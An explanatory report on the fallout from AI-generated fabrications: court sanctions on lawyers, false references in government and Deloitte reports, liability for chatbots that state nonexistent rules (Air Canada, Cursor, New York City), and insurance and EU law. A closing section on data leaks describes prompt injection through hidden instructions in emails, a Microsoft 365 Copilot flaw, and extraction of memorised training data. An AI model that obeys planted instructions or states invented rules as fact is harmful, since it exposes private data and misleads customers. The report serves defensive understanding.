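The mildest outcome is a rebuke. In July 2026 the Tenth Circuit ended its opinion in Lichfield v. Kubler by rebuking a lawyer who corrected a brief only after the judges had asked about it at the hearing. The judges wrote, in a paragraph quoted by the legal writer Bryan Garner, that any such error "should be corrected explicitly and without prompting". Judges differ on when a rebuke is enough. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which the majority reminded a creditor's lawyer to take care, while a dissenting judge wanted sanctions like those the same court had imposed in other recent cases.

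Fines are the most common sanction under Rule 11, and state courts impose them too. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. In LeTennier, a New York appeal, a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem, and told the judges that 90% of the citations were accurate. The court fined the lawyer $5,000 for the fake citations, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

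Paying the other side's costs is usually the heavier penalty. In Whiting v. City of Athens, the Sixth Circuit in March 2026 ordered the lawyers to repay more than $30,000 in their opponents' legal fees, double costs, and a further $15,000 each as punishment. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* notes that the judges had to verify each citation.

Some sanctions fall on the client. On 4 December 2026, in State v. Smith, the Nebraska Supreme Court removed two fictitious citations from a criminal appeal brief, along with the arguments that depended on them. The defendant therefore lost part of the appeal because the lawyer had not checked two cases. The court also referred the lawyer for discipline. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer could not explain the citations and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. The court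 did not decide where the citations had come from, because lawyers must verify citations whatever their source.

A party can also lose the whole case. In Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a judge in Oregon struck the plaintiffs' briefs and permanently dismissed their claims. In another case, a federal judge in New York imposed case-ending sanctions and, in October 2026, ordered the lawyer who had filed false citations to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

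Suspension from practice is rarer. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four nonexistent cases in a suit against the city. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when the federal judge asked for copies of the four cases, the lawyer filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a hearing she offered three other cases with similar names or different dates, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked. The judge fined her $7,500, which she had not begun to pay by the time of her disciplinary hearing.

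The disciplinary complaint behind that suspension covered five client matters, including a roofing dispute that ended in a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so it is a poor guide to the penalty for citing four fake cases alone. Rivera v. Triad Properties is a closer guide. In that case, a federal judge in Alabama suspended a lawyer for three months over fabricated citations, disqualified him and his firm from the case and ordered them to pay more than $47,000 in fees.

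These cases are also more severe than most. Vaquill, which sells legal data, analysed the 587 American entries in Charlotin's database that involved a lawyer, as of October 2026. Only 158 recorded a payment above one dollar, and the median of those payments was $3,000. Only 116 recorded a professional sanction. The largest total was about $110,000, in Couvrette.

A lawyer's response after someone spots the error has a large effect on the outcome. In Fletcher v. Experian (February 2026), the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient had she accepted responsibility. In Lnu v. Blanche (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practicing before it for six months, and said much the same about leniency. A partial correction can make things worse. The lawyers in Couvrette deleted the fake cases but kept the statements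 of law that those cases had supported, and the judge called it a cover-up.

Some commentators think judges have gone too far. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* criticises sweeping sanctions against lawyers from a prominent firm in a prison case. It argues that the motions stated the law correctly, the other side suffered no real harm, and an order for costs would have matched earlier cases. On this view, judges should weigh the harm done. The judges in Whiting, who verified every citation, would answer that the harm includes their own time, even when a filing states the law correctly.

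### Dividing the blame

Several lawyers often sign the same brief. American courts commonly require an out-of-state lawyer to work with local counsel, who knows the court's rules but may add little to the brief except a signature.

In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules by filing a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared the third, the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Receiving the brief late did not excuse the local counsel's breach, but it could reduce the penalty.

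Local counsel in Couvrette had to pay 15% of the defendants' costs for the briefs with fabricated citations, more than $14,000, because he had not participated meaningfully in the case despite a warning. The lead lawyer had to pay the rest, more than $80,000. Local counsel therefore cannot rely on minimal involvement as a defense.

Courts sometimes order firms to pay more than the individuals involved. In a Chicago case at the end of 2025, the judge ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500. But a court may spare a firm that has real controls. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed fabricated quotations. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm because it had an AI policy and had trained more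 than 200 employees.

Judges have also criticized lawyers for missing fabricated citations in their opponents' filings. In Noland v. Land of the Free, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in September 2025 but awarded the other side no fees, because its lawyers had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them. According to the ABA Journal, judges have since used stronger language about such lapses. Noland shows that opposing lawyers do not always check citations, even though they have a motive to.

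### Fabrications in judgments and awards

A fabricated case does the most damage when a judge relies on it. The decision then has the force of law between the parties, and a later reader who checks whether the judgment is genuine will find that it is. Rodriguez calls this process "fake law laundering". American trial judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side, so an invented case in a draft can easily become part of a court order.

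Appeal courts can undo the harm if a party brings the case to them. In Payne v. State, an appeal court in the US state of Georgia vacated a lower court's order that contained fabricated citations. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitral award for a similar reason. Arbitration is private and courts usually review awards only on narrow grounds, so a fabricated citation in an award may be harder to discover and correct.

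By April 2026, a tracker cited in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* listed 16 judges among those responsible for fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that two of the known cases involved American federal judges, whom the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee criticised for publishing faulty rulings. The sanctions described above do not fit judges well, because a judge has no client to compensate and no opponent to repay. The usual remedy is to replace the decision.

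### How many cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains the database of such cases that most courts and commentators cite. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that it listed 2,203 cases worldwide on 19 October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year. The total was 1,455 in mid-May and 712 in late December 2025.

Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, along with some decisions where AI use was only alleged. It excludes bare accusations and fake citations with no connection to AI. An entry may record only a warning or no penalty at all, although the database is popularly described as a list of sanctions. Other trackers are looser. Newsroom America points out that one listed State v. Smith as an AI incident, though the court had made no such finding.

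In 933 of the 2,203 matters, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. This count may understate how common such errors are relative to fabrications, because a misrepresented citation takes longer to expose. Models readily make this kind of error. When Demir gave six generative models a passage and a list of incorrect holdings, the models chose one anyway in 38% to 86% of cases.

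As of October 2026, people without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, and lawyers were involved in 587. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the lawyers' firms had 25 lawyers or fewer, and half were solo practices. Small practices also make up most of the American profession, so these figures do not establish that their lawyers are more careless. Sullivan & Cromwell, a large and leading Wall Street firm, also apologised to a bankruptcy judge in 2026 for a filing with fabricated citations, according to AEI, a think tank.

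Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, searched published Canadian decisions from January 2024 to 10 March 2026 and found 111 in which courts flagged fictitious citations. There were seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026, a pace of about 125 a year. Unlike Charlotin's count, this one includes fictitious cases whatever their origin. Courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 of the 111 decisions.

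Self-represented people appeared in 78% of the Canadian decisions, compared with 59% of Charlotin's American entries. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists them in 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents. These shares depend partly on which bodies the collectors searched. The Canadian and British lists include many tribunals, where people often appear without a lawyer.

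All three counts omit fabrications that nobody noticed and some that judges did detect. A judge may ignore a fabricated citation, deal with it orally or mention it in an unpublished decision. In 54 of the Canadian decisions, the judge noted fictitious cases without naming them, so the total of 211 invented cases is too low.

The counts have grown partly because judges and opponents now know what to look for and collectors keep finding old cases. In October 2026, Charlotin's database held 939 entries dating from before 2026, over 200 more than it had held in total at the end of December 2025. But better detection alone is unlikely to explain why cases involving American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

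### Certification rules

Many courts have responded by requiring filers to vouch for their citations. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its court rules so that filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library reports. Texas gave preliminary approval to a similar rule in June, and the State Bar of California proposed adding verification to its rule on candour. Neither was final in October 2026, according to Demir. Ontario requires parties to certify that the cases in their written arguments are authentic. Canada's Federal Court instead requires them to disclose any use of generative AI. Individual American judges have issued more than 100 orders, ranging from disclosure requirements to outright bans.

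Opponents of certification rules argue that existing duties are enough. The Fifth Circuit considered a circuit-wide certification rule and declined to adopt one. A lawyer who signs a brief in federal court already certifies under Rule 11 that a reasonable inquiry supports it, so a second certificate adds no new duty to open the cases. Lawyers can also sign a certificate without checking, and at least one American lawyer certified compliance with a judge's order to have every citation checked and then filed a brief with hallucinated cases.

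Macintosh Zheng raises a different objection for people without a lawyer, arguing that those who do not know that AI invents cases will sign a certificate in good faith. Disclosure also tells the judge only that a party used AI, not whether the citations are real. Macintosh Zheng is developing a citation checker and so has an interest in the argument, but the argument is sound.

A certificate could still help self-represented people if it included a warning that AI tools invent cases and the address of a free database where they could look cases up, since they would see both at the moment of filing. A signature requirement alone wouldn't give them this information. For lawyers, the certificate is useful mainly as evidence, because a judge can more easily find bad faith when a lawyer has signed a specific statement that every case exists. This matters most in circuits where Rule 11 requires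 more than carelessness.

### Do sanctions deter?

Several judges think the penalties have been too light. In 2025 a federal judge in Indiana wrote that earlier sanctions had evidently failed to deter fabricated citations, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes courts imposing harsher penalties for that reason. Rodriguez agrees and proposes letting judges award fees more freely and ending the 21-day grace period for hallucinated citations.

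The rising counts do not prove the point, because lawyers' use of AI has grown as well. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at American private firms used generative AI at work. If use grew faster than the number of fabrications, the rate per AI-assisted filing would have fallen while the total rose. Nobody knows that rate, or how many lawyers started checking their citations because they read about Mata.

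Small fines may not deter lawyers from filing unchecked briefs. Suppose that checking a brief takes three hours worth $900, and that one unchecked brief in a hundred leads to a fine of $3,000. The expected fine is then $30. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out embarrassment, which may worry a lawyer more than the money. But they suggest that raising the chance of detection would deter as much as raising the fine by the same proportion, and that fee awards matter because they give opponents a reason to check citations.

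Some lawyers also keep filing fabricated citations after a first incident. Pfefferkorn found five who appeared in more than one case, including one whom judges called out in four cases within 30 days. And a penalty cannot deter people who do not know they are taking a risk. Lawyers commonly gave that excuse in 2023, and it is hardly credible now, but many people who represent themselves still do not know the risk.

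Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* proposes that Congress require the federal judiciary to publish aggregate figures on AI-related sanctions. Researchers could then compare courts that require certificates with courts that do not, and courts that impose large penalties with courts that issue warnings.

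## What follows when fabricated sources or rules reach governments, clients and customers?

Outside the courts, usually nobody has the job of checking citations, and no set penalty applies to a false one. Governments and their consultants have published policy documents that cite nonexistent sources, and organisations have quoted nonexistent rules to people as binding. A false source in a policy document seldom gives a legal claim to anyone except the client who paid for the document. Someone who loses money because of a false rule may also be able to sue.

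### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026 South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment, with Cabinet approval. At least six of the 67 references in the 86-page draft cited sources that did not exist. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, an organisation called Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems with the draft. The news site News24 reported the fictitious references at about the same time. These were chimeric references, attributed to real journals and to authors who had never written on the topics (TechCentral, 2026). Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April.

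In a statement reprinted in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026), he called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". A month later the department's director-general told a parliamentary committee that two suspended officials had admitted editing the document with ChatGPT without telling anyone. But she traced the references to a document from Chile, which staff had translated from Spanish as background material. When asked, she would not confirm that the fictitious sources had come from that document while the investigation continued. The officials' admission establishes that they used ChatGPT, but not that it produced the false references. If the officials copied the references from the Chilean document, a rule requiring staff to disclose AI use would not have exposed them as false.

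Committee members doubted that two officials could account for a failure that had passed through drafting, review and Cabinet approval. Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". Days before those two officials were suspended, the home affairs department had also suspended two of its own over hallucinated references in a white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees.

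Malatsi appointed seven unpaid outside experts to check the evidence and references while officials redrafted the policy. A government notice of 12 June formalised the withdrawal, and ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) gave January 2027 as the target for publishing a new draft. By October the date had slipped to March 2027 at the earliest (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*). In November officials told the committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*).

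The fabrications therefore delayed South Africa by at least 11 months. They probably gave nobody a claim for damages, because a draft open for comment does not change anyone's rights.

### Two Deloitte reports

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations, such as looking for work. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On 22 August a journalist, acting on a tip from a welfare academic, asked the department about the report's sources. The department later released emails and letters that described the errors. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under an invented title, to support a point about software design. The journalist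 pointed out by email that the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Correcting the title alone would therefore have left the article misrepresented.

Deloitte's use of AI is well established in this case because the firm explained it in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance released. The employment department had agreed to the use of a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool for two publishing tasks. They asked for a shorter summary of a court case, and they pasted in the source list and draft citations and asked for them to be completed in a set style. Completing the citations looked clerical but carried a high risk of fabrication, because it left the model to supply missing details.

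Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In a letter six weeks later, its chief executive apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). The two letters are hard to reconcile unless the review was poor. Deloitte also told the finance department that its client knew the cause of the errors, but the client replied that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations and had never mentioned generative AI.

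The employment department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte did so. The instalment was about 22% of the total fee of roughly A$440,000. Some press accounts give the refund as $290,000, which is the whole fee in US dollars. Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. The department published a corrected report on 3 October 2025. It replaced that report with a further corrected version on 3 February 2026, according to its web page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

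Deloitte faced consequences beyond the refund. The partner responsible was leaving the firm by December, and officials said they might seek more money if Deloitte had breached the government's code of conduct for suppliers, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the finance department was also reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers. Losing that place would cost a firm that depends on government work far more than the A$97,587 refund.

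The second report was a 526-page Deloitte study of the health workforce in Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province that paid just under C$1.6 million for it. The Independent, a local news outlet, found the false citations in November 2025, six months after the province released the report. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes invented papers that Deloitte used to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. One listed the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy with six co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with. Deloitte Canada admitted that it had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of research citations, denied that AI had written the report, and stood by its recommendations.

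Deloitte reissued the report with corrected citations. No refund had been made public when Paoli wrote. According to Rest of World, the province changed its tender documents, which now require bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI and accept that the government may check for AI-related risks before or after it awards a contract.

### Three other official reports

In May 2025 a US government report on children's health cited at least four papers that did not exist and misdescribed three real ones. The news outlet NOTUS found the errors. Some of the web addresses contained "oaicite", a marker that ChatGPT users have seen in its output, which is strong but indirect evidence that AI was used. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and published a corrected version within hours.

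The corrections went beyond formatting. Tuquero (2025) compared the versions and found that the first cited a nonexistent article for the claim that doctors overprescribe drugs in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases. The second dropped the figures and referred only to evidence that doctors overprescribe one class of drugs. An organisation may be right to say that its findings still hold without the original sources, but readers need to see what now supports each finding.

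Researchers at a German public university found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a threat report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were incorrect. ENISA admitted that AI had introduced false sources into two of its 2025 reports. It later issued a revised version that corrected some of the links, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*.

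The World Bank took down a 2025 report on obesity in South Asia after questions from Retraction Watch, which reports on errors and misconduct in research. A Pakistani academic, Muhammad Azam, had noticed suspect references. Retraction Watch found that 14 of the report's 148 academic references did not exist (*World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*). Nobody has established whether AI produced them.

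Outsiders found the errors in all six reports, and in most cases journalists made them public.

### When a chatbot quotes a rule that does not exist

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within days. Air Canada refused because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page with this policy.

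Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, and won in February 2024. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements in Canadian law. The Supreme Court of Canada set them out in Queen v. Cognos (1993), and the tribunal found each of them in Moffatt v. Air Canada:

1. The speaker owed the listener a duty of care. A company owes one to a customer who is using its website to buy from it.
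2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy.
3. The speaker was careless in making it. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.
4. The listener reasonably relied on it. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another, or check one against the other.
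5. The reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the answer, without which the second element would have been much harder to prove.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

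Moffatt is a weak precedent because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and Air Canada filed little evidence. The chatbot may not have been an LLM, since the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release and the airline did not explain how the software worked. But the reasoning does not depend on the technology. Two weeks after the Moffatt decision, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, similarly held the operator of a business information site responsible for a false statement that no employee had written. The site's software had published a false notice that a company was about to be struck off for lack of assets.

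The fourth element is the most open to dispute today. Many chatbots now carry a warning that they make mistakes, which gives a company a better argument than Air Canada had. That argument is weak if the company also directs customers to the chatbot for questions about the company's terms. In England and Wales, a disclaimer in a consumer contract or notice must also be fair under the Consumer Rights Act 2015.

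Later rulings on invented rules are scarce, partly because companies settle. In April 2025 an AI support agent for Cursor, a programming tool, told a user that each subscription covered only one device. No such rule existed, and a software fault was actually logging people out. Some customers cancelled before a co-founder apologised and refunded the user who had reported the problem. Public bodies have made similar mistakes. In 2024 the news organisation The Markup found New York City's business chatbot telling landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, which city law forbids.

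Few documented cases involve insurance, benefits or banking. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2023 that a bank could break federal law if its chatbot gave wrong answers, but it based the warning mainly on complaints and known risks. In the best-known insurance case, Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs allege that a predictive tool overrode doctors' judgments on elderly patients' care, not that it invented a clause. In 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the contract claims continue because the insurer had promised in its documents that clinical staff would make the care decisions.

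Such errors may be more common than the few known cases suggest. If an insurer's refusal letter quotes a clause 14(b) that does not exist, the claimant has to check the policy to find out. Many people will accept the refusal without checking. If a claimant does complain, the insurer can correct the decision without disclosing how the letter was written.

### What a claimant must prove

A person or client harmed by a fabrication has four main routes to redress. The details differ between countries, so the table gives one jurisdiction for each route.

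| Route | What the claimant must prove | Where proof often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judicial review of a public decision (England and Wales) | A sufficient interest in the matter and a legal error by the public body | The court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same |
| Breach of contract (England and Wales) | A term, a breach of it and, for substantial damages, a resulting loss | The advice was still usable, or the contract limits liability |
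| Misleading conduct under consumer law (Australia) | Conduct in trade or commerce that was misleading or likely to mislead, and a loss because of it | The publisher was a government body not acting in trade, or nobody relied on the statement |
| Professional negligence (England and Wales) | A duty of care, a breach and a loss of a kind that the duty covered | The claimant was not the adviser's client, or would have suffered the loss anyway |

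**Public decisions.** In July 2026 South Africa's Labour Court halted a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees because the chairperson's rulings cited judgments that nobody could find. The municipality argued that the chairperson had probably meant other cases and that the legal principles were sound. *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the judge rejected this argument. She left open whether AI was responsible, but wrote that if it was, "the ruling cannot stand". The chairperson had also been given a chance to explain the citations and had not done so. This was enough to pause the hearing until a full review, because a pause requires only preliminary evidence of a fault.

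In the second case, an employment commissioner relied on a nonexistent judgment to let six former Post Office workers pursue unfair dismissal claims. The Post Office was in business rescue, a procedure that shields a failing company from legal proceedings. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the court criticised the apparent use of unchecked AI but treated the commissioner's ruling as void because business rescue barred the claims, which would have been true even if the citations were genuine. The workers lost a ruling in their favour, although the report does not show that they did anything wrong.

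A fabricated source is strong evidence that a decision-maker did not think the matter through, but may not be enough to overturn the decision. An English court could find that an official cited a fictitious policy and still refuse a remedy because the real policy led to the same answer. If a judicial review succeeds, the court normally quashes the decision or sends it back, without awarding compensation.

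Australia's employment department argued that Deloitte's last instalment was due only for a report that met professional quality standards, and that this report did not. Its task was easier than most clients' because it did not seek damages. To recover them, it would have had to show what the false citations had cost it, while Deloitte insisted that the recommendations were unaffected. A client who ties part of the fee to verified citations avoids most of that argument. Without such a term, the client may have to pay a second expert to show that the advice was wrong as well as badly referenced.

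Australia's consumer law suits a case like Moffatt's because a business can break it by misleading a customer, even without being dishonest or careless. The business's main defence would be that it only passed on someone else's statement. That defence worked for Google in 2013, when Australia's High Court held that the company had not made the misleading claims in advertisements among its search results. A company whose own chatbot describes its refund policy could hardly use the same defence. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, but customers cannot sue under the federal law that bans those practices, so they have to rely on state law or other claims.

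**Professional negligence.** An adviser who gives a client a report full of unchecked citations has probably fallen below a reasonable standard of care, but causation and the scope of the duty are harder to establish. If a welfare recipient loses payments because a department followed a consultant's flawed report, the recipient would normally have to challenge the department's decision, because English courts are reluctant to let people outside the client relationship sue the adviser. In Caparo v. Dickman (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who used the accounts to decide whether to buy its shares. The department could sue the consultant, but would have to show that it would have acted differently with an accurate report.

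A client can sue a lawyer for negligence separately from any court sanction. A client whose case failed because of invented authorities must show both negligence and that the case had a real chance of success.

### Who finally pays?

The person harmed will usually claim against the deployer, since that is the organisation they dealt with. The deployer may then try to recover the money from a consultant, a software supplier, the provider of the model or an insurer.

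Providers' standard terms make it difficult for customers to recover losses from them. In 2025, OpenAI's business terms made customers responsible for checking whether output was accurate and suitable, and capped most liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did promise to indemnify business customers, meaning to cover their losses from certain claims. But those promises mainly concern intellectual property, such as a claim that the output copied someone's text. They do not cover a customer who lost money because the text was false.

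If a hospital group pays €60,000 a year for a drafting tool and loses €500,000 through the tool's errors, a liability cap of one year's fees means it could recover at most €60,000, and only after proving that the provider had broken the contract. A large bank may negotiate better terms, but a small law firm usually cannot. English law gives business customers some protection, because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a supplier's standard limit on liability to be reasonable, though the Act does not apply to every international contract.

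Clients have more leverage over consultants. According to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*, a plan for AI in Australia's public service promises standard clauses that keep contractors fully responsible "regardless of whether generative AI is used". These clauses mostly restate existing law, but they prevent a contractor from arguing that the client accepted the risk by agreeing to the tool. Existing model clauses also require suppliers to provide records of their AI use, but according to Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses*, this duty lasts only while the supplier is using AI to deliver the service. A client would do well to extend the duty to cover the period after the work is delivered, since seven weeks passed between Deloitte's final report and the journalist's questions.

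A consultant responsible for an error may not have to pay for the full loss. Deloitte states in the footer of its Australian letters that a professional standards scheme limits its liability. Such schemes cap the damages that members pay for many professional errors, in return for insurance and other safeguards. The cap did not affect Deloitte's refund of A$97,587, but it could reduce the damages paid after a much larger failure.

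### Insurance

Professional indemnity insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance in the United States, is the relevant policy for bad advice. General liability insurance mostly covers injury and property damage, so it would seldom pay for a false citation. A professional indemnity policy that does not mention AI may well cover a negligent report that a model helped to write, because the insured mistake is the professional's failure to check it. But many such policies do not cover the return of fees, so the firm would normally have to pay for a refund like Deloitte's itself.

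Some insurers are withdrawing cover for this risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, covering claims that arise from almost any use of AI. A firm with that exclusion could lose cover because an employee used a chatbot to format footnotes. Firms need to check the exclusion against a full list of where their staff use AI, including unapproved tools.

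Other insurers sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for claims over a malfunctioning AI tool if the tool performs worse than it did when the insurers assessed it. If a chatbot was right 95% of the time when assessed and still is, the policy may not cover an error among the expected 5%, so the deployer would bear the losses from ordinary hallucinations.

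### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract.

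These are considerable advantages for someone suing an AI provider, but they apply only to certain losses. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It leaves out property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. Pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or damage to property, does not by itself give rise to a claim, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy.

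Most of the losses described so far are economic and therefore fall outside it. Moffatt lost money on a fare, the Australian department paid for a defective report, and an applicant wrongly refused a loan or a benefit also loses financially. A patient injured by a wrong dose in an AI-drafted discharge letter is more likely to be covered, because the harm is physical.

Even the patient faces a difficulty, because the Directive's recitals state that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that a newspaper was not liable as the producer of a defective product for printing harmful health advice. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A provider could argue that a wrong dose is likewise only information. The patient would reply that the software itself is defective because it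 produces unsafe doses in ordinary use, whereas the newspaper was a sound product that contained bad advice. The patient's argument seems the better one for a tool sold to draft clinical documents, and weaker for a general chatbot, but the Court of Justice has not settled the question.

In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, including some outside product liability. People in the EU who suffer purely financial losses still have to claim under national contract or negligence law, usually against the organisation that gave them the false information.

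## How does sensitive data escape through a language model?

Sensitive data can escape through a language model in five main ways. In the best documented workplace leaks, an employee put data into an outside service that the employer had not approved. Data can also escape when a shared conversation becomes public, when an internal assistant shows someone files they should not see, when the assistant follows instructions hidden in a document, and when a model repeats its training data.

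### How each kind of leak happens

Sensitive data can escape through ordinary use of a chatbot, without any malfunction. A chatbot usually runs on the provider's computers, so anything an employee types or attaches goes there. The provider normally stores it with the conversation. Depending on the account and its settings, the provider may also use the text to train later models or let its staff review it.

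Most chatbots let users create a link to a conversation. Anyone with the link can read the page, and if search engines can reach it, strangers can find it by searching. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google results because users had ticked a box that made their shared chats searchable. OpenAI withdrew the option, but taking down a page does not delete copies other people have made.

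An internal assistant can open files that its user should not see, as in OVIC's example of the colleagues' performance plans. A folder with mistaken permissions may go unnoticed for years because nobody browses to it, but the assistant can find it in seconds. Some assistants search through a single account that can open everything, so setting each employee's permissions correctly offers no protection.

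Hidden instructions work because a model receives its instructions and its working material as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An outsider can plant instructions in an email or web page that someone's assistant will later read, a technique called prompt injection. Data can leak only if the assistant also has access to private information and a way to send it out. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security described such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which reads a company's emails and files. The victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by then and knew of no affected customers.

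Models memorise some training text word for word, especially passages that occur many times. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 such passages from ChatGPT for about $200, and some contained people's contact details. A spreadsheet that one employee pastes once is much less likely to reappear in a model's output. The risk is greater for an organisation that trains a small model on its own case files and then gives all staff access to it.

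| Leak | Who could have prevented it | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data entered into an outside service | The employee, or the employer through upload controls and an approved alternative | The chat history in the employee's account; the employer may have only a record of visits to the site |
| Shared conversation | The user who made the link, or the provider by keeping shared pages out of search engines | The public page and any copies in search engines or archives |
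| Internal assistant opens the wrong files | The deployer, which sets the permissions, or the supplier if its software ignores them | Logs of which files the assistant opened for whom, if the deployer keeps them |
| Hidden instructions | The provider or integrator, by restricting what the assistant can send out, or the deployer, by restricting what it can read | The planted document and a log of the assistant's actions; the user may notice nothing |
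| Repeated training data | Whoever chose the training data | The repeated passage, though its origin is hard to prove if the same text exists elsewhere |

### Four workplace leaks

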